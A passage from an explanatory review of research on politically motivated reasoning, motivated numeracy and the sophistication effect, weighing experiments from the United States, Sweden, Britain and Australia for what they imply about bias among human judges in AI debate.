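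Relying on this for less numerate judges would be risky. Among the more numerate students, accuracy was 68 per cent for those who saw the interpretations and 43 per cent for those who did not, but among the less numerate it was only 13 per cent with the interpretations and 28 per cent without. The less numerate students' smaller gap was therefore not evidence of better judgment. About a third of the more numerate students who saw the interpretations suspected that the study had a hidden purpose, such as testing for bias, which may have made them unusually careful.

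### Easier tables, a pandemic and carbon rules

Baker and colleagues asked whether the bias depends on the problem being hard. They gave each participant four political problems and two neutral ones. Some people saw tables with round numbers and totals already worked out, while others saw harder ones. At every level of difficulty, people did better when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate whether or not the answer suited their politics, but the gap in accuracy between the two cases was about the same for them as for everyone else.

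However, the researchers mistakenly wrote problems in which comparing the two counts in the top row always gave the correct answer, whereas in the original experiment it always gave the wrong one. Kahan argues that numerate people have an advantage because they can get past a tempting wrong answer when they dislike it. The mistake largely removed the temptation, so the study could not test his explanation properly.

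The identity effect is more striking because people missed answers that conflicted with their politics even when the table was easy and a shortcut would have led them to the right answer. Baker and colleagues suggest that some participants may have recognised the correct answer and deliberately given another. Others may have reported what they believed about gun laws in the real world instead of what the table showed. A debate judge could do either, and better arithmetic would not prevent it.

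Two further studies are harder to classify, but neither clearly supports the original claim. Persson and colleagues registered their plans in advance for *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), so they could not choose an analysis after seeing which one gave the result they wanted. Maguire and colleagues, three of whom had worked on that replication, say that it failed to find motivated numeracy. Stagnaro and colleagues instead list it under mixed results, together with *Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning* by Guay and Johnston (2022).

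Maguire and colleagues ran their own experiment in October 2020, shortly before the American presidential election. Each participant attempted the skin cream problem and one about COVID-19. The COVID-19 problems concerned lockdowns, masks, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had promoted as a treatment. The researchers expected Republicans and Democrats to misread the figures in opposite directions, but found no meaningful difference between them. The odds of a correct answer were almost the same whether that answer agreed or conflicted with the participant's politics (an odds ratio of 0.99, where 1 means no difference).

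The two parties performed identically, but neither read the tables impartially. Another version of the problem, which the researchers intended to be politically neutral, compared how often patients with COVID-19 and patients with influenza had a dry cough. When the figures showed that coughs were more common with COVID-19, 84 per cent of participants answered correctly. When the headings were swapped, only 9 per cent did. Democrats and Republicans alike expected coughs to be more common with COVID-19, and most of them read the table to fit that expectation.

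Some of the COVID-19 topics may not have divided people in the way the researchers assumed. For example, they expected Democrats to welcome evidence that a vaccine had side effects, because Kamala Harris had voiced doubts about a vaccine approved under the Trump administration. But a few wrong guesses would not explain the result, since none of the topics showed a partisan difference when examined separately. A topic can be politically divisive without producing a measurable identity effect when people interpret data about it.

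The experiment is less informative about motivated numeracy. More numerate participants were no more accurate than others on the political problems, although under both explanations numeracy should help at least when the correct answer is welcome. Without that advantage, it is hard to test whether people use their numeracy selectively.

Hutmacher and colleagues measured each person's bias more directly. Every participant evaluated two fictional studies, one in which stricter rules reduced carbon dioxide emissions and one in which they increased them. They rated each study from 1 (the rules increase emissions) to 6 (the rules reduce them). The studies were equally strong evidence in opposite directions, so an unbiased reader who gave the favourable study a 5 should have given the unfavourable one a 2. Someone who rated them 6 and 3 showed a two-point bias in favour of the rules.

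People who supported stricter rules were more biased towards them, but the relationship was weak, with correlations of 0.09 in the smaller sample and 0.11 in the larger. Attitudes explained only about 1 per cent of the differences in bias between people. An earlier study of mask mandates with the same design found a correlation of 0.34, so the size of the bias seems to depend heavily on the topic.

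In the smaller sample, the link between attitude and bias was somewhat stronger among numerate people, but the evidence was inconclusive. In the larger sample, the estimated difference was close to zero. Numerate people in both samples were better at recognising that the two studies had opposite results. These findings are evidence against motivated numeracy, at least for this topic. They are less useful for judging the identity effect, because Hutmacher and colleagues measured attitudes towards the rules, and whether participants were on the left or the right did not predict those attitudes.

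### A larger and more representative sample

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their experiment to answer Kahan and Peters's objection. They used AmeriSpeak, a probability sample that the research organisation NORC built by selecting people at random from a list intended to cover the whole population. One of the original authors confirmed that the panel was representative enough to meet the earlier criticism. Stagnaro and colleagues also registered their plans in advance and kept the original counts in the table. In January 2022, they gave each of the 2,355 participants a problem on one of five topics that had proved highly divisive in earlier testing.

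Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer was concordant. This effect fell only to 8.1 points when the researchers controlled for people's prior beliefs about the policy. More numerate participants were also more likely to be right, and numeracy helped almost equally with concordant answers (a coefficient of 0.111) and discordant ones (0.110). In the original experiment, it had helped nearly four times as much with concordant answers as with discordant ones. The interaction, which measures how much the identity effect grows with numeracy, was 0.002, or practically zero.

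The sample was also large enough for a serious test. Everyone in it saw a political problem, compared with only about half of the original 1,111 participants, so it provided roughly four times as many relevant answers. By the same rough calculation as before, a study of this size would detect motivated numeracy about 99 per cent of the time if the effect were as strong across these five topics as the original experiment suggested it was for handguns.

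The design answers the objection about handguns less completely. With five topics, only about 470 people would have seen the gun control problem, slightly fewer than in the original. Their pattern was the opposite of the original one. A concordant answer raised accuracy by 19 points for people with below-median numeracy and by 2 points for those above the median. That difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that numeracy protects people from bias about guns. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original one, and that was not significant either.

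Motivated numeracy was supposed to explain why the most capable people are the most divided about politically charged science in general, but the best available test found no sign of it across five major political disputes. Someone could still argue that it existed for handguns in 2013 and has since disappeared, or that it exists for some topic nobody has tested well, but either claim would be much narrower than the original.

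The identity effect is still large enough to cause trouble for AI debate. A difference of 9.3 percentage points can decide the result when a problem is hard, and in several of these experiments people were right only about half the time. A panel of 101 judges from the same party might decide independently, each with a 54.3 per cent chance of being right when the answer is concordant and a 45 per cent chance when it is discordant. Their majority vote would be right about 81 per cent of the time in the concordant case and about 16 per cent in the discordant one. The starting figures are invented to illustrate how voting can amplify a modest bias when all the judges share it.

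These results are a reason to prefer judges who are good with numbers. In the 2023 experiment, numerate people were more accurate even when the correct answer went against their own party, and there was no sign that numeracy widened the gap between the parties. A panel of numerate Democrats should therefore make fewer mistakes about Bob's handgun figures than a panel of less numerate Democrats. It would still make more mistakes than an equally numerate panel of Republicans, so developers would need to consider judges' politics as well as their test scores.

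## Why do educated people disagree more about politicised facts?

In most of the experiments with tables of figures, numerate people were no more divided by politics than anyone else. But American opinion surveys often find wider political divisions among people with more education or knowledge. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) lists subjects on which the best educated or most analytical partisans disagree most, including climate change, vaccine safety, fracking and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. The sophistication effect is the broader claim that political knowledge, education or reasoning skill increases bias or polarization.

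Educated people may disagree more about politicised facts because they are better at explaining away evidence they dislike. But they may also just hold firmer beliefs, built up from what they have read, and apply them consistently to new information, in which case the wider gap would not come from greater bias. Whether a longer debate would bring judges together depends partly on which explanation is right.

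### Readers of political arguments

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two studies with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University in New York. The students first gave their views on either affirmative action or gun control. They then chose eight of 16 arguments on that issue to read, knowing only each argument's source, such as the National Rifle Association or Citizens Against Handguns.

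The students then switched issues and rated the strength of eight arguments, four on each side. Taber and Lodge took the arguments from interest groups and party platforms, edited them to be similarly complex, and repeatedly told the students to be even-handed. They measured political sophistication with 17 general knowledge questions, such as what proportion of Congress can override a presidential veto, and compared the top third of students with the bottom third.

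Students generally rated arguments for their own side as stronger. The table shows how closely their ratings followed their earlier attitudes. A 0 means those attitudes made no difference, and higher numbers mean students favoured their own side more.

| | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, first study | −0.23 | 0.67 |
| Gun control, first study | 0.69 | 0.63 |
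| Affirmative action, second study | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Gun control, second study | 0.10 | 0.48 |

Knowledgeable students favoured their own side every time. Less knowledgeable students clearly did so only on gun control in the first study, where they were about as one-sided as the knowledgeable students. Each figure comes from only 17 to 24 students, and the difference between the groups on gun control in the second study was not quite statistically significant. The evidence that more knowledgeable students were more one-sided therefore comes mainly from the ratings on affirmative action.

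The students' choice of reading was more consistent. On both issues and in both studies, knowledgeable students chose arguments from groups on their own side 70 to 75 per cent of the time. Those who opposed stricter gun control typically opened six arguments from the NRA or the Republican Party and two from groups on the other side. In the rating task, knowledgeable students and those with strong views spent 25 to 50 per cent longer on arguments against their own position. The thoughts students wrote down in the second study suggest they used this time to look for objections.

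Taber and Lodge measured the students' attitudes again after each task. Among knowledgeable students who had rated the affirmative action arguments, two people who began 10 points apart tended to finish almost 13 points apart, although both had read the same balanced set. On gun control they finished about 11.5 points apart, but this change was significant only by a lenient standard. Less knowledgeable students moved apart nearly as much as knowledgeable ones after rating the affirmative action arguments.

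An AI debate would prevent some of this, because the judge cannot read only the debater she agrees with. However, the rating task also presented both sides equally, and it still pushed some students further apart.

### Climate change and other contested science

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change on a scale from 0 to 10. They also tested participants' knowledge of basic science, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and their numeracy, using 14 mathematical problems. If ignorance caused low concern, people with higher scores should have been more worried. They were very slightly less worried, with perceived risk correlating at −0.05 with science literacy and −0.09 with numeracy.

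These small averages combine results that differed by worldview. Egalitarian communitarians rated the risk at 7.4 on average, and hierarchical individualists at 3.15. As combined scores for science literacy and numeracy rose, concern rose slightly among egalitarian communitarians (*r* = 0.08) and fell slightly among hierarchical individualists (*r* = −0.12). The two groups were therefore furthest apart among people with the highest scores. This was also true for nuclear power.

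This is good evidence that teaching people science would not by itself close the gap, but much weaker evidence that knowledge is an important cause of it. The correlations were so small that the scores accounted for only about 1 per cent of the differences in concern within each group, while the groups' averages were more than four points apart.

Kahan and colleagues suggested that knowledgeable people are better at finding evidence for their group's position and explaining away evidence against it. A survey cannot show people doing this, so they called the explanation provisional and said it needed experimental testing. Their numeracy experiment the following year was one such test.

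Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the pattern on six topics, using 2006 and 2010 data from the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. They measured education by a person's highest qualification, whether they had taken science courses at both high school and college, and their score on a science quiz. The table shows where the gap between liberals and conservatives grew with each measure, counting only results significant at the 1 per cent level.

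| Subject | People | General education | Science courses | Science quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 985 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Big Bang | 2,058 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | 141 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | No | No | No |
| Genetically modified food | 835 | No | No | No |

Some of these differences were large. For human evolution, a statistical model estimated the ratio of an extreme liberal's odds of accepting it to an extreme conservative's. This ratio was about five times as large among people who had taken science courses as among people who had not. The climate change result is less secure because it comes from only 141 people. The survey asked how concerned people were about climate change, which does not directly measure whether they believed in it.

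The two subjects without a growing gap had caused public controversy but had not become disputes between left and right. This fits the claim that education divides people only after a belief has come to signal membership of a group. It also suggests a simpler mechanism, which need not involve distorting evidence. Drummond and Fischhoff speculate that educated people may be more likely to know their group's position, and so what they are expected to think or say.

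Another possible explanation is overconfidence, since education may increase people's confidence faster than their knowledge. Earlier surveys found that partisan gaps also widen among people who merely believe they know a lot about science, which skill at interpreting evidence would not explain.

### Does the pattern extend to other subjects?

Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, suspected that researchers had generalised from a few unusual topics. They asked two samples of Americans (691 and 1,018 people) about 17 scientific and pseudoscientific claims, all on topics that people in a pilot study had considered politically divisive.

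People's politics correlated above 0.2 with their answers in both samples on only two of the 17 claims, those about global warming and whether biological sex can be ambiguous. People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to accept the scientific position across the claims as a whole (correlations of 0.36 and 0.34), and the researchers found only weak evidence that reasoning ability widened political gaps.

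This result limits the sophistication effect more than it refutes it. Several of the claims concerned topics such as acupuncture and essential oils, which have never signalled party loyalty, whatever people in the pilot study assumed. Identity protection does not predict a political gap on those topics. But the result means developers should not expect educated judges to be more divided on scientific questions in general.

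Pennycook and colleagues also ran two experiments on climate change, the subject where they had found the strongest political differences. They asked participants to evaluate arguments in a partisan way. If skilled reasoners are especially good at serving their side, this instruction should have polarized them more than other people, but skill was, if anything, associated with less polarization. Following an instruction to be partisan may differ from the unconscious motive that Kahan describes, so the experiments do not rule that motive out, but they weaken the case that people with more skill will generally use it for their group.

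### Two judges with different prior beliefs

People who give evidence the same weight can still disagree, as Daphne and Rita did in Kahan's climate example. To see how further evidence affects such a gap, suppose that bans on carrying concealed handguns lower crime. Two judges, Ruth and Owen, hear about a series of independent studies, and each result is four times as likely if bans lower crime as if they do not. Ruth starts with odds of 1 to 4 that bans lower crime, and Owen with odds of 4 to 1.

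After one study, Ruth multiplies her odds by 4 and reaches 1 to 1, while Owen reaches 16 to 1. The last column below shows what happens if Ruth instead gives each discordant study a likelihood ratio of 1. The numbers are illustrative.

| Studies heard | Owen | Ruth, ratio of 4 | Ruth, ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 94% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 98% | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 94% | 20% |

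Ruth and Owen nearly agree after three studies if she gives the studies their proper weight, but if she gives them no weight, even a hundred would not change her view. A milder bias would only slow her down. If she used a ratio of 2 instead of 4, she would need four studies to change her view as much as two should have.

Education could widen the gap in this example without any bias. Someone well read on gun policy might start at odds of 1 to 400 instead of 1 to 4, and would need five such studies, not two, before thinking that bans probably lower crime. A well-read person on the other side might start equally far in the other direction. In a survey, these two people would be much further apart than Ruth and Owen, and each might also rate the other side's studies as weak. Enough good evidence would still bring their views together.

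Taber and Lodge took this explanation of their own results seriously. They acknowledged that a person who has thought hard about an issue may have good reason to trust her conclusions over new claims from political opponents, and that one could replace the word "bias" with "skepticism" throughout their article. They also sympathised with the opposing view that someone who distorts all new information until it supports what she already thinks cannot learn from the world, however carefully she formed her original opinion.

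### Doubting the evidence or doubting the source

Kahan counts a judge as showing identity-protective cognition only if the likelihood ratio she assigns to the evidence depends on her identity. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, 2024) explains that his preferred test keeps the evidence the same and changes whether it suits a person's group. His numeracy experiment did this by swapping the column headings.

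Tappin and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which Kahan used the same approach with the Cognitive Reflection Test. Participants took the test and then judged how well it measured open-minded and reflective thinking. He told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher, and told others that sceptics do. People on the left considered the test more valid when told that accepters score higher, and people on the right when told that sceptics do. These differences were largest among the participants who scored best.

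This looks like skilled reasoners protecting their group, but prior beliefs could produce the same answers, as they could with the ratings of experts. Someone who is sure about climate change has a reason to doubt a test of open-mindedness on which sceptics do better. If good reasoners are quicker to notice when a claim conflicts with their beliefs, they would show the largest differences even without a motive to protect their group.

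Tappin and colleagues argue that most studies of the sophistication effect have this problem, because reversing a result so that it offends someone's politics usually also makes it contradict what that person believes about the facts. *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021) repeats the objection, and *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2021) extends it to research on political motives in general. Tappin and colleagues also cite Druckman and McGrath (2019) on how hard it is to tell a biased belief from an unbiased one.

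Part of the difficulty is that a person can give evidence very little weight because she distrusts its source. Suppose Ruth thinks an honest study would favour handgun bans 80 per cent of the time if they work and 20 per cent of the time if they do not, which gives the ratio of 4 from before. But she also thinks there is an even chance that the research group behind the studies reports success whatever it finds. The chance of a favourable report is then 90 per cent if bans work and 60 per cent if they do not, so its ratio is only 1.5.

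More reports from the same group would hardly help. Ten favourable reports in a row would have a combined ratio of about 1.1, because an honest group would probably have had at least one unfavourable result by then. Ruth would mostly learn from the unbroken run that the group always reports success. These numbers are invented too, but they show that an unbiased judge can see a lot of evidence, barely change her mind, and look very much like a judge who is protecting her identity.

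Controlling for prior beliefs only partly solves the problem. When Stagnaro and colleagues did so, the identity effect in their table task shrank only slightly, which suggests that prior beliefs about the policy were not the main cause there. However, a person's group may have shaped those beliefs. If so, researchers who control for them remove part of the effect they want to measure, but researchers who don't may count reasonable doubts as bias. Ditto and colleagues, quoted by Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, call this "an empirical catch-22".

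Asking people to rate evidence can also be misleading, because evidence they rate poorly may still influence them. Tappin and colleagues give an example from a 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which women read research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee rated the research less favourably than other readers did, but they still became considerably more worried about getting the disease. Similarly, a judge might call Bob's figures weak but still lower the probability she gives to Alice's answer.

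### A test with a known likelihood ratio

Tappin and colleagues designed their own studies to compare how much people changed their minds with how much they should have. In the first, 501 American adults, recruited online, saw 16 political statements from fact-checking websites. Half of the statements favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans, and half of each set were true. One true statement was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under President Trump.

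Participants gave the probability that each statement was true and then saw a signal, the word "TRUE" or "FALSE". The researchers told them that each signal had a two-thirds chance of being correct, and participants had to show they understood this before starting. After all 16 statements, they gave their probabilities again.

A signal that is right two thirds of the time has a likelihood ratio of 2. If a Democrat thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the unemployment statement is true, her odds are 2 to 3. Seeing "TRUE" should raise them to 4 to 3, or 57 per cent, and seeing "FALSE" should lower them to 1 to 3, or 25 per cent. The calculation includes her starting belief, so that belief can't be mistaken for bias. If she updates fully on signals that suit Democrats but barely updates on signals that suit Republicans, a strong prior belief does not explain the difference.

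The design also deals with most doubts about the source, because every signal is equally reliable whichever party it favours. Some participants might not have believed the researchers about this, so a second study measured how informative people thought the signals were.

Tappin and colleagues found little evidence that people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more politically biased in how they changed their minds. But those people consistently ended up closer to the correct probabilities. One would expect this if skilled reasoners combine their prior beliefs with new evidence more consistently than others do.

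The result is only partly reassuring for AI debate, because a one-word signal gives a clever person nothing to criticise. The students in Taber and Lodge's studies read real arguments, with premises to dispute and sources to distrust, and a debate offers many more of both. Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that they had to simplify the information to calculate the right answer. Their studies show that skill does not bias people's use of evidence when its strength is plain, but they don't show whether it does when people have to judge that strength themselves.

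### When would a longer debate help?

If judges disagree only because they started with different beliefs, more rounds of debate should help, as more studies helped Ruth. The evidence has to be new, though, because hearing Bob repeat the same comparison five times should not shift anyone's beliefs five times as much as hearing it once.

A judge who doubts the source needs a different reply. If she thinks Bob's criminologists always find what they want, he has to show that they have also published results that went against their own side, or use figures from people she trusts. The debate may take longer, but the judge can still reach the truth. But if her likelihood ratio stays at 1 because accepting the evidence would threaten her identity, more rounds of evidence will not change her verdict.

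Glüer-Pagin and Spectre describe another possibility. They argue that Kahan's explanation of motivated numeracy involves people being motivated to reason, but not motivated reasoning as he defines it. On his account, a numerate person who dislikes the answer that a quick look at a table suggests will keep working, but her dislike need not change how much weight she gives a comparison once she has made it. A debater could correct a judge who stopped working too soon by making the comparison for her. But in designs like Michael and colleagues', where the judge decides when the debate ends, she might end it while her own side was ahead and never hear the correction.

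Researchers could begin to separate these cases by recording a judge's probability after every round, as Michael and colleagues did. A judge who moves from 20 to 30 to 42 per cent is responding to the evidence, though slowly. If she stays at 20, the opponent can ask what is wrong with the figures and supply others that meet her objection. If she doubted the source, she should now change her estimate. If she finds a new objection each time, but raises none when the same figures support her own side, identity protection becomes the more likely explanation.

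## Does the pattern hold outside the United States?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were American, and American politics may be unusual. If identity-protective cognition depended on a two-party system or on disputes like the one over guns, developers could avoid much of it by recruiting judges in other countries.

Four experiments outside the United States used the same kind of problem as Kahan and colleagues' numeracy experiment. Participants see a table of counts that they can read correctly only by comparing rates. In *Motivated reasoning when assessing the effects of refugee intake*, Lind, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) asked Swedes about refugees and crime. A later Swedish experiment used that topic again and added gender quotas. Connor and colleagues asked a mostly British sample about border policy, and Nurse and Grant asked Australians about closing coal-fired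 power stations.

| Experiment | Sample | Identity effect | Did it grow with numeracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lind and colleagues | 1,015 Swedish adults | Yes, 19 to 20 points | No, and it may have shrunk |
| Later Swedish experiment | 1,211 Swedish adults | Yes, 13 to 14 points | Shrank on refugees, may have grown on quotas |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 people, mostly British | Yes, but modest | No |
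| Nurse and Grant | 504 Australian voters | Yes | Yes |

### Refugees, quotas and border policy

Lind and colleagues gave each participant a skin cream problem and a fictional study of Norwegian communities, some of which had taken in refugees. They chose Norway so that people would be less tempted to answer from their beliefs about Sweden. Swedish opinion on refugees did not follow the usual left–right lines, so they instead asked people whether they saw themselves more as "Swedes", who owe more to their fellow citizens, or as "world citizens", who owe the same to everyone. About 85 per cent of voters for the Moderate Party, a large right-wing party, placed themselves on the right, but only about half leaned towards "Swede".

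When the table linked refugees to rising crime, 69.3 per cent of nationally oriented people read it correctly, compared with 50.5 per cent of globally oriented people. When it linked refugees to falling crime, the figures were 42.1 and 62.1 per cent. The groups did not differ significantly when the table was about skin cream. The bias came mainly from people with strong identities. People near opposite ends of the scale differed by more than 30 points, while those just either side of the middle did not clearly differ.

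More numerate people were generally more accurate. When the table linked refugees to rising crime, the gap between the groups shrank by about 4 points with each extra correct answer on a six-question numeracy test, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. When the table showed the reverse, numeracy made no clear difference to the gap. This is weak evidence that numeracy protects people from the bias, and it does not support motivated numeracy.

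Prior belief could explain part of the gap. The question about world citizenship asks what people owe to foreigners, so it probably captures opinions about immigration as well as identity. Some participants may also have understood the table but still given the answer they preferred. *Learning Facts About Migration* describes an experiment about refugees that tested this by giving some people a response format designed to encourage truthful answers. In that experiment, insincere answers explained only part of the gap.

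The later Swedish experiment gave every participant one problem about refugees, in which crime had fallen, and one about gender quotas, in which companies with quotas had performed worse. Nationally oriented people were 14 percentage points less likely than others to get the refugee problem right. People who put equality in the labour market ahead of employers' free choice were 13 points less likely than others to get the quota problem right. Neither difference in outlook affected accuracy on a problem about skin lotion, so the groups seem to have been equally able to read a table.

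Half of the participants had only 45 seconds for each problem. The time limit made them less accurate on both political topics but no more biased. On refugees, the gap narrowed as numeracy increased. On quotas, it stayed fairly steady in the raw percentages but appeared to widen in the statistical model. Numeracy may have different effects on different topics, or it may have no effect and both results may be due to chance.

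Connor and colleagues showed some participants figures on whether a stricter entry policy made recent immigrants more or less radical, and measured identity with Kahan's two worldview scales. When the figures showed that the strict policy worked, egalitarians and communitarians did worse, and hierarchical and individualistic people did better. The evidence was modest (*p* = 0.03 for one scale and 0.04 for the other), and the two results are not independent because they come from the same answers.

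The effect did not increase with numeracy, but the experiment had little chance of detecting an increase. The researchers had planned to recruit 1,600 people but could not afford to. They later estimated that their sample was large enough to detect an interaction with numeracy that explained about 0.8 per cent of the variation in answers. The identity effect explained about half as much. Like Ballarini and Sloman's sample, this one had few people with low numeracy, since participants averaged 5.4 correct answers out of seven.

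Before they saw the table, all the participants spent ten minutes researching the general subject online. Half searched as usual, and half used rbutr, a website that links articles to rebuttals. The two groups read the tables about equally well, although some people reported that rbutr broke down. Because everyone did research, the experiment cannot show whether research reduces bias. Even after this research, only 43 per cent chose the right answer.

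### The Australian result

Nurse and Grant ran their experiment shortly before Australia's 2019 federal election. Half of their participants planned to vote for the Greens and half for One Nation, a right-wing populist party. In the political problem, participants had to decide whether closing coal-fired power stations would cut local carbon dioxide emissions by at least 30 per cent.

Grant reported in The Canberra Times' *We asked people to do climate change maths* that participants solved the skin cream problem 48 per cent of the time. Only 27 per cent of One Nation supporters were right when the figures showed that closures cut emissions, and 37 per cent of Greens supporters were right when the figures showed that closures did not.

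The partisan gap was wider among more numerate people. Among those who answered seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly, a One Nation supporter was reportedly only 5 per cent as likely as a Greens supporter to recognise that emissions had fallen. This may be a ratio of odds, in which case the difference is less extreme than it sounds. If 80 per cent of those Greens supporters were right (odds of 4 to 1), about 17 per cent of the One Nation supporters would be (odds of 0.2 to 1).

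This is the strongest support for motivated numeracy from outside the United States, but it comes from a small study. Nurse and Grant cite an estimate that a good test needs at least 1,036 people, about twice as many as they had. If they divided people evenly between the four versions of the problem, about 63 supporters of each party saw each version, and only some of those supporters were highly numerate.

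One Nation supporters also appeared to show a political bias in one of the two skin cream versions, though the topic gave no obvious reason for one. Nurse and Grant thought this might be a statistical accident and used only the other version in the rest of their analysis. If chance can produce such a pattern for skin cream, it may also have contributed to the pattern for climate change.

The topic is also a problem. Burning coal releases carbon dioxide, so a table showing that closures do not cut local emissions is surprising regardless of politics. A numerate Greens supporter might reasonably suspect that she had misread it.

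However, supporters of two parties so far apart probably cared more about the answer than most people in the Swedish and British samples did. Numeracy might widen the gap only among people with very strong commitments. But Stagnaro and colleagues found no such widening in a sample more than four times as large, on five topics that sharply divide Americans.

### Surveys of climate beliefs

Surveys cover many more countries than the experiments do, so they can better show where a topic divides people. In 2016, psychologists at the University of Queensland asked 5,323 people in 25 countries and territories whether human activity or natural processes caused climate change. They correlated the answers with several measures of ideology. A positive number in the table means people who were further right, more hierarchical or more individualistic tended to be more sceptical that humans were the cause.

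| | Left–right | Hierarchy | Individualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Australia | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Sweden | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| United Kingdom | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Germany | −0.04 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Brazil | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Japan | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| India | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The United States had the highest correlation of all 25 places on each of these measures. Across the whole survey, about three quarters of the correlations between ideology and scepticism were not statistically significant. However, the survey excluded people who failed an attention check, which left an average of about 160 respondents per country. Each correlation could easily be off by 0.15 in either direction, so the British results are compatible with no link or a moderate one.

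Conservative ideology and climate scepticism were more closely linked in countries with higher carbon emissions per person. The researchers suggest that where fossil fuels matter more to the economy, industry has more reason to encourage doubt and the public has more reason to welcome it. They contrast climate change with the damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in aerosols and refrigerators. Fixing that problem also meant regulating business, but governments agreed to do it in the 1980s with little public resistance. This suggests that conservatives have no general objection to environmental science and that doubt about climate change became part of their politics in some countries. But high-emission countries also tend to be rich, so the survey cannot show that fossil fuel interests are the cause.

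National wealth also seems to matter for the sophistication effect. *Right-wing ideology reduces the effects of education on climate change beliefs* (Czarnek, Kossowska and Szwed, 2020) found that in more developed countries, educated people on the left were more likely than less educated ones to accept climate change, but education made less difference on the right. According to PsyPost's *The link between education and support for climate change is weaker* (2020), more educated people on the right were more sceptical in only a few highly developed countries, including the United States. Members of the research team told Science in Poland, in *Education and political views*, that this pattern is very rare and mainly American. In Polish data from 2016, education affected people's views but politics mattered little.

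*Trust in climate scientists is associated with political ideology*, an analysis of 10,641 people in 26 countries, found a similar but weaker pattern. Trust was generally high but somewhat lower on the right. This gap was slightly larger among educated people, though that difference was uncertain.

Like the survey on the white-male effect, these surveys show that beliefs differ by group, not that people weigh evidence differently. A weak correlation between political position and belief doesn't show that people judge evidence impartially either. In spring 2016, Swedes' position on the left–right scale was only weakly correlated with their views on climate change, but that December, Lind and colleagues found gaps of about 20 points in how accurately Swedes read figures on refugees.

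### Do the worldview scales work abroad?

A survey can also miss a division because it sorts people into the wrong groups. The Queensland researchers had to adapt Kahan's American worldview statements for use in other countries. For example, they replaced a reference to "blacks, women, homosexuals and other groups" with a general reference to minority groups.

A larger problem was that answers to the statements worded in the communitarian direction did not correlate well with each other (Cronbach's alpha of 0.56). The researchers dropped these statements and kept only the ones worded in the individualist direction, and they made a similar cut to the hierarchy scale. This made the scales more consistent, but people who tend to agree with any statement they read would now score high on both individualism and hierarchy. If this tendency is more common in some countries than in others, it will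 distort comparisons between them.

More than 90 per cent of the scales in the survey reached an alpha of 0.6, a more lenient standard than the 0.7 that the American versions meet. But even a consistent scale may measure different things in different places. A Swede and an American who both agree that the government interferes too much may have very different governments in mind. Because the labels are relative to each sample's average, someone who counts as a hierarchical individualist in an egalitarian country might be classed as an egalitarian in the United States.

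Connor and colleagues argue that the scales suit Europeans and cite successful uses in Britain and the Netherlands. Those studies date from 1998 to 2002, so they may have used older questionnaires rather than the list of statements that Connor and colleagues took from a 2007 article by Kahan's group. The experiment itself is better evidence, since both scales predicted which figures people misread.

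Left–right position is not a reliable substitute for how liberal or conservative people call themselves, because the two are uncorrelated or negatively correlated in some communist and formerly communist countries. India's negative correlations in the table might therefore reflect different meanings of these labels, a real difference in who doubts climate science, or chance.

The evidence is weakest for Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Queensland survey covered eight places in Asia, four in Latin America and only one in Africa (South Africa), and its samples outside the richer countries overrepresented educated people. None of the four experiments took place in any of these places. Religion, caste, region or loyalty to a government might matter more there than either of Kahan's scales, and the existing studies cannot show whether these identities make people read unwelcome figures less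 accurately.

### Choosing judges by country

Developers could still use these differences when they recruit judges. A Swede may not belong to any group that has a position on whether handgun bans lower American crime, so she could compare Alice's three quarters with Bob's five sixths more impartially than many Americans would. But if the next debate is about refugees and crime, she may be as partisan as an American is about guns. Developers would therefore have to assess neutrality for each question as well as each country.

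A first step could be to ask potential judges for their view of the disputed fact and check whether the answers divide by group. This is easy, but it requires knowing which groups to compare. In Sweden, left–right position predicted errors about refugees less well than national or global orientation did. A better test would use two versions of the same figures with the headings swapped, as Lind and colleagues did, and compare how often each group of potential judges gets each version right.

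Developers would need to repeat these checks, because a topic's political meaning can change. The Conversation's *Almost 90% of us now believe climate change is a problem* (2022) describes a poll of about 1,100 Australians, which found that views on climate change had become less partisan since 2019. In parts of Europe, they may have become more partisan. *Populist Attitudes, Ideology, and Climate Change Beliefs* (Mancosu, Biancalana and colleagues, 2026) compares six European countries and finds stronger ideological differences over climate change in Germany and Sweden, probably because the issue had become more politicised there. The Queensland survey had found almost no left–right difference in Germany and only a weak one in Sweden. The studies used different samples and questions, so the contrast does not prove a change, but it is a reason not to rely on results from 2016.

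Foreign judges also have disadvantages. They usually know less about the country in question, so they depend more on what the debaters tell them. Some will also have taken a side after following American news.

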